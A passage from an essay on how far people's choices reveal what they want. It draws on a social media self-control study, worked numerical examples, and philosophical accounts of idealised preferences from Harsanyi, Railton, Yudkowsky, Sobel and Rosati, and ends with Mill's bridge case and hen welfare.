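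People who had received the payments kept using social media less after the payments stopped. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, and that what someone wants this week depends partly on what she did last week. The limits also reduced use, by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. Someone who is happy with her future choices has no reason to restrict them, so this reduction is good evidence that many people weren't happy with theirs.

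Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. The limits removed 22 minutes, less than half of that. The evidence for the rest is less direct because it depends on the model's plausible assumption that people underestimate their future lack of self-control and so don't protect themselves enough.

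The 31 percent is the share of use that people would not choose in advance. This definition makes the earlier choice the standard and the later one the problem. To see what this assumes, suppose that half an hour of scrolling in bed is worth 6 to a woman at the time, and the tiredness it causes the next day is worth minus 8. She counts anything that isn't happening now at 70 percent of its value.

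| When she decides | Pleasure of scrolling | Cost of tiredness | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At breakfast | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | sets a limit |
| In bed | 6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | scrolls |

She knows the same facts at breakfast and in bed. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule would leave scrolling and sleeping unranked, because she chooses each over the other in some situation. If her choice at breakfast is right, scrolling leaves her 2 worse off. If her choice in bed is right, scrolling leaves her 0.4 better off and the limit is a nuisance.

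The usual argument for trusting her choice at breakfast is that she then weighs the evening and the next day equally, whereas in bed she favours the evening just because it has arrived. She would also agree with her breakfast choice on almost any other day, before or after. But when she plans ahead, she may forget how lonely the evenings are. Suppose scrolling is worth 9 to her but she remembers it as only 6. She still sets a limit at breakfast and scrolls in bed, so an observer sees the same behaviour, but now the pleasure exceeds the cost even when she counts both in full.

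The observer can separate these cases by having her keep a diary for a month, so that she remembers what her evenings were like. If the diary shows that scrolling is worth 9, then at breakfast she will count it at 6.3 against 5.6 and drop the limit. If it confirms that scrolling is worth 6, she will keep the limit. A limit that people renew after living with it therefore deserves more weight than one they set once after reading an article about sleep. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* says that participants reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, which also favours the choice made at breakfast, though people who agree to join a study of phone use may be inclined to report improvements.

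Even so, the results don't mean that people would be better off without social media. Lena Song, one of the economists, told Woods and Vanek Smith (2021) that it adds tremendous value to people's lives. People would still choose about two thirds of their use if they decided in advance, although some of that use may come from people who are afraid of being the only one to leave, and limiting one person's phone doesn't remove that fear.

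### A better-informed self

An observer could also avoid choosing between breakfast and bedtime by appealing to idealised preferences, which are those a person would have in a situation that never occurs. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between someone's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, and her true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

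Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), adds a step by asking what a fully informed version of someone would want the actual person to want. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The extra step matters because the two have different needs. A fully informed Lonnie has no use for a guidebook, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to have one.

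Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the idea to everybody at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B even though he has decided on box A.

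Fred and Lonnie each lack one or two facts, but problems arise when the informed self has to know everything. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single viewpoint could take in all the lives someone might lead. To compare them, a fully informed person would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the others. She can't experience the contentment of someone who has never seen anything beyond an Amish village while she remembers ten years of singing in nightclubs.

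She might try the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it isn't clear why her reaction to recovering them all at once should determine what she really wants. Without the forgetting, the order of the lives would affect her preference. Suppose the woman who moved from the village to the city ends up preferring the city, but would have preferred the village if she had moved in the other direction. Both versions of her would know the same facts about both places, yet have opposite preferences.

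Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that knowledge changes people, so the informed self may be very different from the actual person. A timid woman who vividly understood every danger and every adventure open to her might become reckless, or might never leave the house, and the actual woman could reasonably ask why she should follow the wishes of either. Sobel raises the bleaker possibility that the informed self would look down on an ordinary life so much that she would rather it ended. Yudkowsky was aware of this kind of problem and wanted the AI to consider how far an extrapolated wish was from anything the present person would recognise.

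People who hold the conditional view of revealed preference object, more practically, that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, so those who appeal to her are usually guessing, and they tend to guess that she would agree with them. The ideal case also doesn't show what people would want if they were only slightly better informed, such as the commuter after reading a leaflet about the buses.

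This is right about prediction, but defenders of idealised preference can reply that prediction was never the whole problem. A good model of the phone user correctly predicts that she will set a limit at breakfast and scroll in bed, but that doesn't settle which choice her phone should follow. The phone's designer has to add a judgement, for instance that people choose better when they know more and aren't exhausted. Harsanyi and Railton make the same kind of judgement. I think most people would agree that the reply succeeds for modest improvements like theirs. It doesn't justify appealing to a fully informed self, because Sobel's and Rosati's objections to that idea apply whether or not the goal is prediction.

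A reasonable compromise is to give more weight to situations that the person could reach and that improve on her present one in ways she would accept. Lonnie would accept the correction at once if a doctor explained it. In a sense, the caged hen also accepts a correction after a few minutes in the run.

### Questions that change the answer

If nobody can bring about the improved situation, an observer could ask her what she would do in it, but Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that this works for only a question or two. His example is someone putting a price on a small violin. The price might depend on the time of day and on whether the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. With unlimited questions, an observer could find these patterns and decide which to ignore. But each question makes the person think, and after a couple of them her attitude to the violin has changed.

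Suppose one group of people is asked only "What would you pay for this violin?" and offers £40 on average. Another group is first asked whether they value handmade things, and offers £60 on average. If the observer assigned people to the groups at random, he knows that the earlier question raised the average offer by about £20. But he can't ask the same person for a first answer under both conditions, so he doesn't know what any one of them would have offered in the other group.

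The £60 may still reflect what the buyers want. People usually trust an opinion more when they have thought about it, and the question may have reminded buyers of something they care about. But it may equally have made them want to seem like people who appreciate craftsmanship. An observer can get some idea of which happened by checking a month later, when the conversation has faded. If the second group would still pay £60, the question probably helped them see what they wanted or gave them a lasting new want. If they have gone back to £40, the conversation mostly explains the higher price.

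The problem is worse for more important questions. If a friend asks a contented wife whether she would leave her husband if she had her own income, her answer may reflect how she feels about the marriage after hearing the question more than how she felt before. People are also bad at predicting their own tastes, so watching what someone does over several weeks can be better than asking her today what she will want in each of them.

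### Respecting a choice or overriding it

John Stuart Mill discussed a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought a passer-by may seize him and pull him back if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall in the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Pulling him back relies on a guess about what he would want if he knew the bridge was unsafe. The guess is acceptable because it depends on one fact, and he can confirm or reject it a minute later.

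Someone who claims that a person would choose differently in another situation can often create that situation instead of acting as if it had occurred, because most cases allow time for a warning. Jensen told Dominican boys what school was worth and left them to decide. Allcott and colleagues offered people limits on phone use without imposing them. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that policymakers consider measures to help users follow their own long-run preferences. Such a limit does override a user's choice in bed, but she set it herself and can decide at the next breakfast not to renew it.

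Removing an option needs a much stronger case than adding one. Suppose the mother who can't feed her daughter values the marriage at 3 and hunger at 1. Banning such marriages without offering anything else takes her from 3 to 1. Providing food might be worth 8 to her, and would also show whether she ever wanted the marriage. The claim that she only thinks she wants it doesn't justify a ban, though there may be other good reasons for one, such as the daughter's own wishes, which the mother's choice doesn't reveal.

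Adaptation calls for something similar. If a woman has stopped wanting an education because she never had the chance of one, her lack of interest is a good reason not to force her to attend a school, but it hardly counts against building one. The builders can check Khader's third condition, because they expect at least some women to change their minds once the school is open and they have seen others go. If hardly any have done so after several years, even though they have time to attend and nothing to fear from their families, the builders should consider that they may have been wrong about what the women wanted.

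Hens can't set limits for next week or argue with a farmer, and he has to house them somewhere, so he can't always leave them to choose for themselves. He can still go by what they choose once they know both options, provided they are able to judge the choice. In 1978 Ian Duncan gave an example of a choice they can't judge. Hens keep going into nests that shut behind them, where they may wait for hours after laying an egg, without food, water or company. They may not be weighing those hours when they go in. Nicol and her colleagues later found that hens will wait six seconds to get 22 seconds at the food rather than wait two seconds to get three, so they can look ahead a little. But a farmer would get a better idea of whether they mind the nests by leaving the door open.
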